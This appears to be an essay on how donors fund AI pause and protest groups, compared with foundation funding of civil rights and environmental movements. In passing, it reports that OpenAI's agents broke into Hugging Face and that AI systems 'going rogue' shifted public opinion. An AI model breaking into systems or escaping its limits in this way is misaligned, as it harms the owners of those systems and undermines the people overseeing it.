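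American foundations would have trouble funding Stop AI because its members have deliberately blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. The British group Pull The Plug can appeal to funders more easily because it is nonviolent, says it isn't against AI as such, and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how Britain uses the technology. According to its *About Us* page, its money comes from memberships, foundations and individuals, and one of its five listed team members is a fundraiser. On 5 December 2026, it and the climate group Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people through central London. Groups like these can draw on donors and activists who have never been involved with AI safety funders.

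*Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* (Wise, 2026) describes a better-paid effort called Irreplaceable, which was offering $2,000 a week for work on an anti-AI media campaign. Wise calls it "ostensibly grassroots" and links it to effective altruism, partly because one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. That connects the two groups, but it doesn't show that the center or its donors paid for the campaign.

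### Larger budgets for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does not have this problem. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched with $1.6 million. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million. These gifts total $16.3 million, more than 27 times what PauseAI had spent since 2023.

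Moskovitz's gift is the best evidence so far about what he will and won't support. MIRI thanks him by name without mentioning Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, so it's unclear whether Coefficient's staff were involved in the decision. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, yet he gave $10 million to MIRI, which wants Anthropic and its competitors to stop. This counts heavily against the theory that his stake makes him unwilling to fund the company's opponents. It also suggests that he doesn't find the demand for a halt too embarrassing to support.

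MIRI's case is weaker evidence about protest. MIRI has done research for decades, and Open Philanthropy had funded it years before MIRI turned to advocacy. Its donors also don't have to answer for what strangers do at a protest. Moskovitz could be comfortable with MIRI's demand and still dislike PauseAI's methods.

ControlAI also has a radical demand and fairly conventional methods. It wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, according to its *Superintelligent AI*. It began as a think tank, then started emailing British MPs and members of the House of Lords to ask for meetings. *Overview AI Safety Outreach Grassroots Orgs* reports that ControlAI met 70 of them in an early pilot, and 31 agreed to oppose superintelligence publicly. ControlAI also gives the public templates for writing to their representatives and supports people who make videos and other content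 about AI risk.

Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, has said that ControlAI's budget is an order of magnitude larger than PauseAI's. That would be up to $2 million a year if he was comparing it with PauseAI's average since 2023, or about $6 million if he was comparing it with PauseAI's likely rate of spending in mid-2026. He didn't say who funds ControlAI.

The Future of Life Institute spends more on marketing and communications than either PauseAI group spends in total. That spending came to $5.8 million in 2025, according to its *Financial Statements*. In the comments on PauseAI's appeal, one supporter said that the institute's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and wondered whether PauseAI had a reputation problem. Fournes blamed a lack of reach, noting that the institute had spent $17 million in 2024. But he also said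 that people like the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a middle position. More money would help PauseAI reach more people, but it might not persuade Bengio to sign.

Donors other than Coefficient have done more to widen the range of demands that get funded than the range of tactics. A group can now raise millions of dollars to argue that nobody should build superintelligence, but raising that much for local organisers and marches is much harder.

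### Buterin's endowment

The institute can afford this because of a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to Longterm Wiki. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes the gift as unconditional, with part of it serving as an endowment. Buterin has no formal or informal role in the institute's decisions.

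In 2025 the institute spent $46.2 million, about 7% of the gift's original value, including $26.7 million in grants. Its audited accounts list $45.2 million in income from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit with the institute's executive director on its board. (This isn't Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure.) All other contributions that year totaled $36,821. The Lightcone Foundation's money is probably some or all of the Buterin endowment, because the institute says it covered its spending from "funds functioning as an endowment".

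An endowment suits a funder of controversial work. Buterin can't threaten to stop giving if a grantee embarrasses him, and the institute doesn't have to spend time looking for new donors. The institute also refuses money from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic. But this independence means that people outside the institute have little power to correct its choices.

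The institute's choices are broader than Coefficient's in some ways. Its highlighted grants for 2025 supported an investigative project on AI companies, videos for a mass audience, a faith-based initiative in Utah and a conservative-sounding "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project. They also supported a fellowship that helps people start policy careers in Europe, which is ordinary inside work. None of the highlighted grants went to a protest group.

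The Future of Life Institute chooses many of its grantees through open calls. In *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a call for public engagement projects, applicants first sent a short pitch with a 200-word statement of their track record. The institute then invited some of them to submit full proposals. The short pitch takes little work for a small group, though a new group has little track record to describe.

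Large grants still tend to go to experts. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) announced $1.95 million for a professional association, nearly ten times what the institute had granted PauseAI US two months earlier. The association may be able to use the money better. The institute has already called publicly for a pause and doesn't need to stay on good terms with AI companies' owners, so caution about either can't explain why it gives protest groups so much less.

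### Tallinn's evaluators and matching gifts

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the other obvious place for a campaign group to apply. Its evaluators change regularly and are guided by Tallinn's priorities but don't have to follow them, according to the fund's answers to applicants' questions, reposted by Granted AI. A new evaluator who likes protest could therefore greatly improve a group's chances, but the group can't plan a budget around that possibility.

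Tallinn also makes grants through a small Initiative Committee, made up of himself, the fund's advisers and two to five anonymous voters. The committee finds projects itself, which could be quick, but organisers can't apply to it and don't know who most of the voters are.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges in its 2025 round, which helped MIRI. In a matching pledge, the fund promises to add a set amount, such as 50 cents, one dollar or three dollars, for every dollar that others give, up to a limit. Applicants who accepted some of their money in this form were evaluated more favorably. A match gives other donors a reason to hurry. MIRI received $1.3 million of its $1.8 million in direct gifts on or after Christmas Day, when it still had to raise most of the money needed to earn the full match. Some of those donors may only have been meeting a tax deadline, since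 $582,000 arrived on 31 December.

Matching works best for organisations that already have generous supporters. MIRI's 350 donors gave an average of about $5,000. If the fund had offered PauseAI US three dollars for every dollar raised by its software appeal, the group would have received only $19,125 in matching funds for the $6,375 it raised. A protest group with many poor supporters might do better with an ordinary grant as large as the maximum match, because it wouldn't have to find wealthy donors first.

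The main alternatives to Coefficient are also less independent of one another than they look. Tallinn is one of the Future of Life Institute's five directors. The institute says he takes part under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others, but he still has a say in both its funding and his own. He also owns Anthropic shares. Encode has received money from both Tallinn and the institute. A campaigner who failed to persuade Tallinn would have to rely mostly on Buterin's endowment, individual donors and the crowdfunding site Manifund.

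In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen of Manifund asks what would happen if AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to such a fall. A commenter on a draft thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would also be less valuable if AI had stalled. That argument is less reassuring for pause groups, because if governments agreed to a pause and share prices collapsed, campaigners would still need money to defend the agreement.

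### Money for elections

Elections have attracted far more money than protest. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million, half of it in February 2026. Safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on congressional and other races by mid-October, according to an analysis reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). That is about 80 times PauseAI's spending since 2023.

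Some of this money came from people who work on AI. Curi names donors at OpenAI and Redwood Research, and describes Guardrails Alliance, which had backing from technology workers and had raised $11.7 million. Guardrails has a 501(c)(4) arm and a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Curi mentions no gifts from AI company staff to pause groups.

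Not all the donors were trying to buy a particular policy. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving because of Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation. He had seen cryptocurrency companies frighten candidates in 2024 and didn't want AI companies to do the same. He gave to Democrats and Republicans who seemed willing to take AI risks seriously.

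The super PAC Leading the Future launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October 2026 and had a little over $20 million left. The difference suggests that some of the original sum was only pledged, or went to related groups. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected, and the super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter.

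Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against its biggest target, Alex Bores, a New York politician who supports AI regulation. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. On the other side, Guardrails spent $1.2 million against candidates backed by Leading the Future, and another new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Public First gave a further $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener.

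Totals for the two sides are hard to compare. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leaders to industry-affiliated political groups. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it doesn't measure opposition to regulation. The groups may also not have spent all of it, whereas Curi's $48 million is spending on races.

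Hashim and Irwin conclude that the safety coalition is now willing to outspend Leading the Future. Transformer, which published their piece, is funded by Coefficient and plainly sympathises with one side, but the filings they cite support their account of the super PAC's trouble. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, published in the left-leaning Intercept, Sledge (2026) also found AI super PACs changing tactics amid bipartisan backlash.

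### A wider range, or a bigger moderate end?

Election spending is a new tactic for AI safety donors. Most of it pays for mass communication, so it widens the range of tactics they fund, but it doesn't build local groups like PauseAI's chapters. A super PAC can buy advertisements in one district for a month and then leave. Voters have no say in its positions, and a few donors can close it by giving their money to something else.

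Election money also mostly supports moderate demands. Guardrails and Public First support candidates who favour regulation, and Anthropic has no reason to fund candidates who would shut it down. Safety-minded donors who want to win a seat in Congress will also tend to choose electable candidates over those with the most ambitious positions on AI. That is sensible in an election, but it means more election money won't by itself increase support for a pause.

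However, politicians have gone further than most of this money was meant to push them. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI. Even Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin attribute the change in mood mainly to AI systems going rogue and the public's reaction. If they are right, pause campaigners gained more from those events than from donations, and election money mattered mostly because it made candidates less afraid of industry spending.

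Some campaigners have tried to combine outside work with electoral campaigning. The organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, assembled a coalition of more than 50 groups to press politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money. According to QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, the coalition includes the climate group Sunrise and the progressive network Indivisible, which have their own members and donors. *Announcing Humans in Control* proposes that volunteers attend presidential primary events and ask candidates of both parties what they would do about AI. This would cost very little, and the volunteers could learn how to organise.

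The growth of election money could still make it harder for protest groups to raise funds. Someone who wants to help quickly can write a large cheque to a super PAC and see advertisements within days, while a local chapter might need a year to become useful. But the two don't always compete for the same money, because charities can't pay for election campaigns. Money that donors have already put into foundations or donor-advised funds remains available for PauseAI US and its lawful protests. One reader of PauseAI's appeal considered giving to PauseAI US instead, partly because of a donor-advised fund.

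### Living on a few donors

Large donors dominate the budgets of most of these organisations, including those outside Coefficient's selection process. The table gives each organisation's largest known funding source. The share for PauseAI is based on the reported 2025 gift, and the share for PauseAI US is based on the assumption that it spends the whole grant in 2026.

| Organisation | Money and period | Largest known source | Share |
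|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $45.4M income, 2025 | Lightcone Foundation | over 99% |
| MIRI | $16.3M raised, December 2025 to early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | 61% |
| PauseAI | €715,000 raised by the end of 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 59% |
| PauseAI US | $440,000 projected budget, 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 45% |
| PauseAI UK | about £100,000 a year until mid-2026 | PauseAI | 100% |

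The Future of Life Institute may now play the same funding role for the two largest pause groups that Good Ventures plays for the wider field. PauseAI UK was even more exposed because its money came from PauseAI, which depended on the institute, which in turn depended on Buterin's gift. A change of priorities at the institute could have closed PauseAI UK's London office even if the staff there had done nothing wrong.

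Relying on one donor for a large share of income is less dangerous when the money comes early enough to build reserves. MIRI got 61% of its recent money from one person, but it got the money in advance and roughly tripled its reserves. It had expected to spend much of 2026 raising funds and could hire people instead. A group with four months of money has to raise more even if the timing is bad. Da Rui and Fournes wanted a fundraising director so that PauseAI would never again be "one grant away from closing", but the position was in their $1 million plan, not their $300,000 one, so PauseAI needed a large gift before it could reduce its dependence on such gifts.

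The most ambitious plan for PauseAI cost $3.5 million a year and included its first paid campaigns, several more regional organisers and about ten times as much support for chapters. Even the cheapest plan exceeded Coefficient's usual minimum, although PauseAI's past budget did not.

Gates argues that underfunding can give campaign groups a "scarcity mindset" that stops them from acting even when they could achieve something ambitious. This is one former organiser's judgement, and groups with too much money can also waste it. But timing matters especially for campaigns. PauseAI built a system for responding quickly to events but had used it only once by June 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, PauseAI faced one of the best opportunities in its history with about three months of money left.

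Volunteers fill some of the gap. Fournes worked full-time for two years without pay, and another volunteer quit a job in software to do the same. In late 2025 PauseAI asked donors for €21,000, enough to pay ten volunteers €175 a month for a year. One week's pay at Irreplaceable would cover one volunteer's stipend for about ten months. PauseAI also makes grants, typically of less than €2,000, for events and other projects.

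This keeps PauseAI's costs low, but it means many of its most active people must have savings, a tolerant family or a lot of free time. In *PauseAI US*, Elmore criticised the international group for putting volunteers in leadership positions and said she would use money to hire staff who could coordinate them. She acknowledged her bias as head of the US group. PauseAI later moved in the same direction, advertising four paid jobs in 2025, including leaders for its British and French chapters.

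One advantage of depending on the Future of Life Institute is that grantees have little reason to be polite to AI companies. PauseAI does get some help from Google, and lists among its achievements a grant of free advertising worth $10,000 a month, which Google offers to many charities. That is $120,000 a year, more than half of PauseAI's average cash budget. The grant hasn't noticeably softened PauseAI's campaigning, since the February march in London went to the offices of Google DeepMind.

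Pause groups' criticism of others has lost them more support within AI safety than among their main funders. In the comments on PauseAI's appeal, Dave Kasten said Elmore had made unwarranted personal attacks on him and others, partly because he had attended a conference with Anthropic staff. He said he would never give to PauseAI US while Elmore was associated with it, and that he wouldn't give to the international group while it kept a similar name and failed to explain the two groups' early links. The international group could therefore lose money over posts by Elmore, whom it doesn't employ.

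But another reader, Caleb Biddulph, looked through the same posts and liked many of them. He was searching for organisations that wouldn't soon have plenty of money from Anthropic's staff, and thought Elmore's hostility to the company made PauseAI US a good candidate.

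## How foundation money changed earlier social movements

Some pause groups depend on a few large gifts. Sociologists have studied this kind of dependence since the 1970s, mostly in the American civil rights movement. The usual worry is channeling, in which outside money shifts a movement toward moderate, professional tactics without any donor ordering the change. For example, a group might give up sit-ins for lawsuits because lawsuits are easier to fund, while still wanting to end segregation.

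Co-optation goes further, because the group abandons its aims. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis cites a 1969 book by Robert Allen as an early account of co-optation. Allen argued that the Ford Foundation used grants to tame the Congress of Racial Equality, a militant civil rights group, and move it from black power to black capitalism.

Foundations can make a movement more moderate just by choosing which groups to fund, even if no group changes. If they support moderate groups and turn down militant ones, only the moderates can hire staff.

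Researchers don't always distinguish selection from channeling. In *Beyond Channeling and Professionalization*, Edward Walker reviews two common explanations for why foundation money is associated with moderation. One is selection, in which foundations more or less deliberately pick moderate groups to protect their own elite position. The other is channeling in the strict sense, in which groups become more moderate and professional because they need money to survive. A funder worried about its influence should care which explanation is right, because attaching fewer conditions to its grants could reduce channeling but would do nothing for groups it never funds.

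### From a first grant to a different kind of group

Suppose a volunteer group with 200 members holds a protest every month and applies for its first foundation grant. The foundation chooses it over a rowdier rival, partly because links with radicals could hurt the foundation's reputation. The grant requires budgets and progress reports. Edward Walker notes that such demands are often so extensive that only fairly professional organisations can meet them. The group's volunteers have day jobs and struggle to do the paperwork, so the group hires a director.

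Paid staff then change how groups organise and act. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of sociology lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin, summarises Staggenborg's research on American pro-choice groups. She found that professional activists tended to introduce formal membership lists, voting rules and governance structures, and that professionalised groups moved toward more institutional tactics. These changes also helped the groups form coalitions and survive when conditions were bad.

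In the example, the director needs results to report before the grant comes up for renewal. Meetings with officials are easy to count, so they become a goal, and the group cuts its protests from twelve a year to four. Members can object, but their dues no longer pay for the office. They may become what the sociologists McCarthy and Zald called "paper" members, who give money but neither take part in the organisation nor control it.

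Nobody involved acted in bad faith, and the process could have stopped at any point. If a foundation had given five years of general support and asked for a short annual letter, the members would have had much more power.

Funders can also push a group in directions that aren't especially cautious. An organiser writing in The Forge knew that the funding paid for the job, but also knew that standing on a bridge with a sign reading "Immigrants Mow Our Lawns" was a terrible idea. A press conference seemed harmless, but it distracted from plans the local coalition thought would work better. The coalition's members lost some control over tactics, even though a publicity stunt isn't obviously more moderate than their own plans.

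### Protest came before the money

McCarthy and Zald argued in the 1970s that professional organisations with outside money accounted for much of the activism of the 1960s. Jenkins and Eckert tested this in their 1986 paper *Channeling Black Insurgency*, which combined newspaper data on Black protests and riots with data on elite funding. They asked whether outside money had started the movement and whether it later co-opted or channeled it.

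The study found that external funding did not start the mobilisation, which came first. It also found that funders favoured moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and that this steered movement organisations in a more moderate direction. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a team of civil rights lawyers, was the kind of professional group that benefited most. Funding declined after 1973, once disruption had subsided.

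But Jenkins and Eckert didn't find wholesale co-optation. Donors gave some money to groups they knew were militant, apparently to support them. The funding also didn't seem to distract the movement from its more militant "Black power" agenda.

The order of events is good evidence that donors did not create the movement, but much weaker evidence on whether they shortened it. Donors might have stopped giving after 1973 because they had wanted calm and now had it, or because newspaper coverage had faded and their own interest had too. Protest could also have declined for reasons unrelated to money, and the moderate groups may just have outlasted it.

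In a 1984 study, Haines looked at how militancy affected the income of moderate groups. Radicals could cause a backlash that hurt moderates, or frighten donors into supporting moderates as the safer choice. Sociologists call both possibilities "radical flank effects". Haines found that funding for Black organisations rose between 1950 and 1970, both for the movement as a whole and for the moderates. He concluded that the radicals' militancy had increased the moderates' funding.

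Haines counted more than foundation grants. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of his later book, lists individuals, churches, unions, corporations, government and other organisations among the funding sources he counted. One recipient, the National Urban League, also dominated the totals. In *Organizational Issues*, the scale on a graph of seven groups' funding goes up to $16 million a year, but only to $3.5 million when the League is left out. A change in government support for that one moderate group could therefore have had a large effect on the total.

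Haines's explanation is plausible, but militancy and moderate groups' income rose while many other things were also changing. Growing public sympathy for civil rights could have brought in donations even without the militants. The explanation would be stronger if moderate groups' income jumped soon after particular riots or militant campaigns, and jumped more for groups that donors saw as alternatives to the radicals.

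### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Francis studied the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, and its grantee, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), by reading what they wrote to each other and to their own colleagues. To find out what the NAACP cared about, she also read and coded its board minutes from 1911 to 1940, 319 sets in all. In every year until 1931, the board gave more attention to lynching and mob violence than to labour, education or voting. After that, its attention to education rose sharply.

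The Garland Fund was an unlikely funder to make a movement less radical. Charles Garland had at first refused his million-dollar inheritance because he objected to capitalism, and most of the fund's directors were radicals. Garland told the directors not to use the money to control any recipient's policy. The fund's first grants to the NAACP, of $2,500 and $865.50, paid to publicize a federal anti-lynching bill.

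In May 1929, with its assets dwindling, the fund stopped accepting applications and decided to support only projects sponsored by its own directors or committees. James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black director of the fund, had recommended in 1924 that it make fighting lynching its first priority. In October 1929, a committee of directors drew up a plan that would have given the NAACP about $300,000 but set aside only $10,000 for work against lynching, the smallest item in the budget. In 1930 the committee cut the plan to $100,000 and removed the work against lynching. The money would pay for lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing. The directors approved the smaller plan by six votes to five.

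Much of the new programme came from Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer. Walter White of the NAACP was slow to send him a draft, and eventually asked Ernst what specifically he wanted. When White sent one, he said it followed Ernst's suggestions and that he had "no pride of authorship". Historians had treated White's planning memo as a sign that the NAACP itself chose to focus on education. The joint committee that oversaw the grant had three representatives from the fund and two from the NAACP.

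Then the Depression destroyed much of the fund's wealth. In 1933 it approved $10,000, with perhaps another $10,000 to follow. Charles Hamilton Houston, who became the NAACP's full-time lawyer in 1934, thought this was too little for national campaigns on both schools and transport, so he concentrated on schools. That work led to the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

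Francis describes the Garland Fund's influence on the NAACP as "movement capture", meaning that a funder uses its money to change the agenda of an organisation that badly needs it. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had supported the NAACP and no donor had given it $1,000 or more. Other scholars explain the change as "organizational maintenance", in which the NAACP sensibly chose work that it could get funded. Francis accepts that this is partly right but thinks it hides the objections of the NAACP's Black leaders and white donors' power over them.

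The letters are strong evidence that the fund pushed lynching off the programme, but weaker evidence that it led to the final choice of schools, which Houston made for practical reasons after most of the money had disappeared. A grant of $10,000 also can't explain two decades of lawsuits by itself. The NAACP's lawyers, some of whom Houston had trained, probably came to believe in the strategy. The organisation also kept lobbying Congress for a federal law against lynching.

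Channeling only partly describes this case. The NAACP kept its broad aim of equality, and the fund didn't introduce it to litigation, since it had already won a Supreme Court case, *Moore v. Dempsey*, in 1923. The main change was in the issue it focused on. Francis believes that *Brown* would never have happened without the fund's money. If so, a funder took control of a movement's agenda and helped it win one of its greatest victories, while a campaign that its leaders considered more urgent was underfunded.

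### Foundations and forest certification

Foundations can also change a movement by creating new organisations. In the 1980s and 1990s, activists pressed large timber companies and retailers to stop destroying forests. Mongabay's *Timber certification is not enough to save rainforests* (2010) credits this pressure with bringing companies into the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from forests that meet its standards. The council's founding members in 1993 included the Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group.

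Foundations supported the Forest Stewardship Council from the start. The MacArthur Foundation's *Forest Stewardship Council* lists $100,000 in 1992 to establish an international certification body, and $900,000 in total by 1999. Certified wood was of little use without buyers, so MacArthur and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund also backed a North American buyers' group in 1997, according to the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Sustainable Forestry*.

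Candid's *Managing a Funder Collaborative* describes how this work grew into a network of 35 to 40 organisations, including the Ford Foundation, that met twice a year. One participant estimated that foundations had started or funded "ten, maybe fifteen" institutions. Certified forest in the United States grew from nothing to more than 50 million acres in the seven years to 2001. These are the funders' own figures, and acreage doesn't measure how much forest management improved.

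According to Edward Walker's summary of Bartley's 2007 study of this programme, the foundations supported certification instead of groups that might have boycotted timber companies, which fits the usual account of channeling. But Bartley also found that disruptive protest and certification sometimes reinforced each other. A retailer facing protesters outside its shops had more reason to buy certified wood, and protesters could demand something specific that the retailer was able to do. By supporting certification, the foundations may therefore have made protest more effective, even though they mostly left others to fund the protests.

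The foundations may not have avoided campaigners completely. Fran Korten, who started the collaboration at Ford, recalled that some funders wanted to support campaigns and advocacy and that there was room for this. She also warned other grantmakers about the fine line between suggesting and dictating. When dozens of funders agree on a strategy, a grantee who dislikes it has few other sources of money.

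After three decades inside the council, Rainforest Action Network announced its resignation following the 2025 General Assembly, accusing the council of tolerating fraud and opening some of the last intact forests to logging. The group may have kept its independence all along, or it may have lent its name to a weakening standard for too long.

### Patronage that helped militants

Some donors funded the people whom cautious foundations avoided. The Field Foundation supported both lawyers and organisers. According to Inside Philanthropy, it became the largest backer of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and was a main supporter of the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee. Highlander trained civil rights organisers, including John Lewis and other leaders of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), one of the movement's more militant groups. Lewis's first job after leaving SNCC was at the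 foundation.

The Voter Education Project of the early 1960s shows how hard it is to infer a grant's effect from a donor's motive. Barker argues in *Do Capitalists Fund Revolutions* that the Kennedy administration arranged foundation money for voter registration to draw Black support away from sit-ins and to gain votes. James Forman of SNCC was also suspicious, and later called the project a "tax dodge" for foundations friendly to the Democratic Party, according to *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*. But even if the donors wanted a quieter movement, SNCC used the money to work in the rural areas where the violence was worst and to expose the denial of the vote there.

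Forman could do this because SNCC already had organisers with their own strategy. A group that existed only because of the grant would have found it much harder to take the money and ignore the donor's purpose.

### Why cause and selection are hard to separate

In a hypothetical movement, ten groups each spend $100,000 a year. The five moderate groups spend 20% of their money on protest and the five militant ones spend 80%, so half of all spending goes to protest. A foundation then gives each moderate group an extra $200,000.

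| | Total spending | Spending on protest | Protest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grants | $1 million | $500,000 | 50% |
| After the grants, if no group changes | $2 million | $700,000 | 35% |
| After the grants, if the moderates also halve their protest share | $2 million | $550,000 | 27.5% |

Selection alone lowers the protest share by 15 points, and channeling lowers it by another 7.5. Someone who saw only the first and last rows could easily attribute the whole drop to channeling. Protest spending rises in both cases, so a movement can look more moderate even as its protests receive more money.

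Nobody knows what a group would have done without its grant. A group may turn moderate first and then look for a foundation that likes moderates. It may also turn moderate because its leaders are getting older, or because the government has conceded enough to make negotiation worthwhile. Some groups change to attract a grant before they apply, so the prospect of money affects them before any grant appears in the records.

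The most convincing study would compare groups that narrowly won grants with similar groups that narrowly missed them, and follow both for years. None of the civil rights studies does this. Francis traces how one organisation changed and uses private letters to explain why, but has no other organisation to compare it with. Jenkins and Eckert studied the movement as a whole, so they can show where the money went more easily than why a particular group changed its tactics. *Foundations of feminism* draws on nearly 6,500 grants connected with American women's groups and causes between 1970 and 1990, but these mainly help to show which groups and claims foundations sustained.

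Funders can also select between whole kinds of institution. Edward Walker cites research by Rojas showing that the Ford Foundation had shifted its support from African-American political organisations toward university Black Studies departments by the 1970s and 1980s. This would have mattered even if no political group changed, because young activists looking for paid work would have found more of it in universities.

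### A field that began with experts

AI safety developed in nearly the opposite order from the civil rights movement. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the field to small circles of transhumanists and philosophers, who wrote the early work on AI risk with money from a few private donors. MIRI began in 2000 aiming to speed up the creation of general AI, and turned to the risks in 2005. Under Open Philanthropy, the field had received $330 million by 2023. The first groups calling for a pause in AI development appeared only that year.

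These experts mostly described AI risk as a technical problem for researchers. Campos and Schiff contrast this with climate change and animal welfare, which campaigners presented early on as social problems. People who think better computer science is the answer have little reason to recruit the public. If they thought the problem was how companies behave, they might copy Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner with few resources who ran advertisements and demonstrations against companies such as Revlon while also talking to their employees.

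Channeling steers a movement that already exists, so it doesn't explain well why AI safety had so little outside work before 2023. Funders might still have kept such work from forming through selection, by making research the obvious career for worried people before they had founded anything. Drawing only a few people into research could have had this effect. If one in fifty of the field's roughly 1,100 full-time workers had become an organiser instead, there would have been 22 more organisers, about as many people as PauseAI listed in 2025, apparently including volunteers.

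Prevention is unlikely to explain the field's earliest years, because MIRI's founders were already writing for a small intellectual audience before any very large donor arrived. It is more plausible after ChatGPT's release, when the public was interested and some organisers were asking for money.

Those organisers were protesting anyway in 2023, on small donations, two years before the Future of Life Institute's largest known gift to PauseAI. On a tiny scale, this matches Jenkins and Eckert's finding that mobilisation came first and patronage followed. Organisers also get little funding outside AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Leery of Supporting Grassroots Organizing Need to Rethink How They Evaluate* puts grassroots organising at a steady 3% of funding from 2011 to 2019. But 3% of the $566 million that AI safety funders gave in 2025 would be $17 million, many times what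 all the pause groups raised, so organisers' share of AI safety funding looks extremely low even by that standard.

Civil rights groups also had more sources of support. The Ford Foundation then had four times the assets of its closest rival, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, but Haines also counted churches, unions and thousands of individuals among the movement's supporters. AI safety relies much more heavily on its largest donors and has no equivalent of the Black churches. Campos and Schiff see this reliance on a few wealthy donors as a weakness, citing the collapse of FTX.

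Coefficient's turn toward active grantmaking closely resembles the Garland Fund's decision in 1929 to design its own projects. But the Garland Fund had to work through the NAACP, whose leaders had their own priorities and left a record of their frustration. When Coefficient recruits a founder for a project its staff have already outlined, the grant has no earlier agenda to displace. The founder may agree completely with the plan, which avoids the conflict Francis describes but also removes the person most likely to object.

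### Have AI safety groups changed tactics to win grants?

There is little sign so far that funders have led AI safety groups to soften their tactics. Campos and Schiff suggest that close ties with AI companies may make core organisations less able to fund work that looks too hostile to the industry, but they don't name a group that softened its tactics for money. Grantees still criticise AI companies in public. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions were having a chilling effect, but the known cases were more about grantees' subjects and associations than about protest.

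PauseAI is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of channeling. After the Future of Life Institute's reported gift, it hired more paid staff, which is how channeling usually begins. But its protests then grew. Making chapters raise their own money could also give local members more power, which channeling usually takes away.

MIRI moved from research to campaigning for a halt, the opposite of what channeling predicts, and still attracted large gifts. The Center for AI Policy kept asking for binding rules until it ran out of money. It learned from congressional staff that audits were more welcome than a pause, so not every move toward moderation comes from donors.

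These cases are a biased sample, because a group that dropped a protest to please a grantmaker would have no reason to announce it. The grant documents would probably describe the new plan as the group's own idea, much as White's memo did. Francis needed private letters to learn what had happened. The equivalent evidence in AI safety would be emails and early proposal drafts, especially from groups that started with a campaign and ended up with a research grant.

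PauseAI is also a weak test of whether donors moderate the groups they fund, because its main donor, the Future of Life Institute, had called for a pause and had little reason to want a milder campaign. Pressure to moderate would be more likely from a donor who liked PauseAI's people but had doubts about marches, and none of the large gifts PauseAI is known to have received came from such a donor.

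## How donors paid for disruptive climate protest

Climate philanthropy resembles AI safety funding more closely than civil rights funding does, because its largest donors also began by funding experts. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on an expert-led strategy. Its main goal in the United States was a national limit on carbon emissions, which failed in the Senate in 2010. In 2019 a much smaller set of donors started a fund for groups that block roads and interrupt sports events.

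### The expert-led plan

*Design to Win* (2007), a report by California Environmental Associates, set out the strategy for six sponsoring foundations, including Hewlett and Packard. The consultants asked more than 150 experts how philanthropy could best cut emissions, then ranked the options by cost, carbon saved and whether delay would lock in decades of pollution. A cap on carbon was among the top priorities. Donors were then spending about $200 million a year on climate change, and the consultants wanted about $600 million more.

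They advised donors to win an American law by developing model policies, analysing bills, educating voters and legislators, and building broad coalitions. They assumed that the United States and Europe would adopt a carbon price and that only the timing and design were undecided, so donors who agreed had little reason to pay for organisers.

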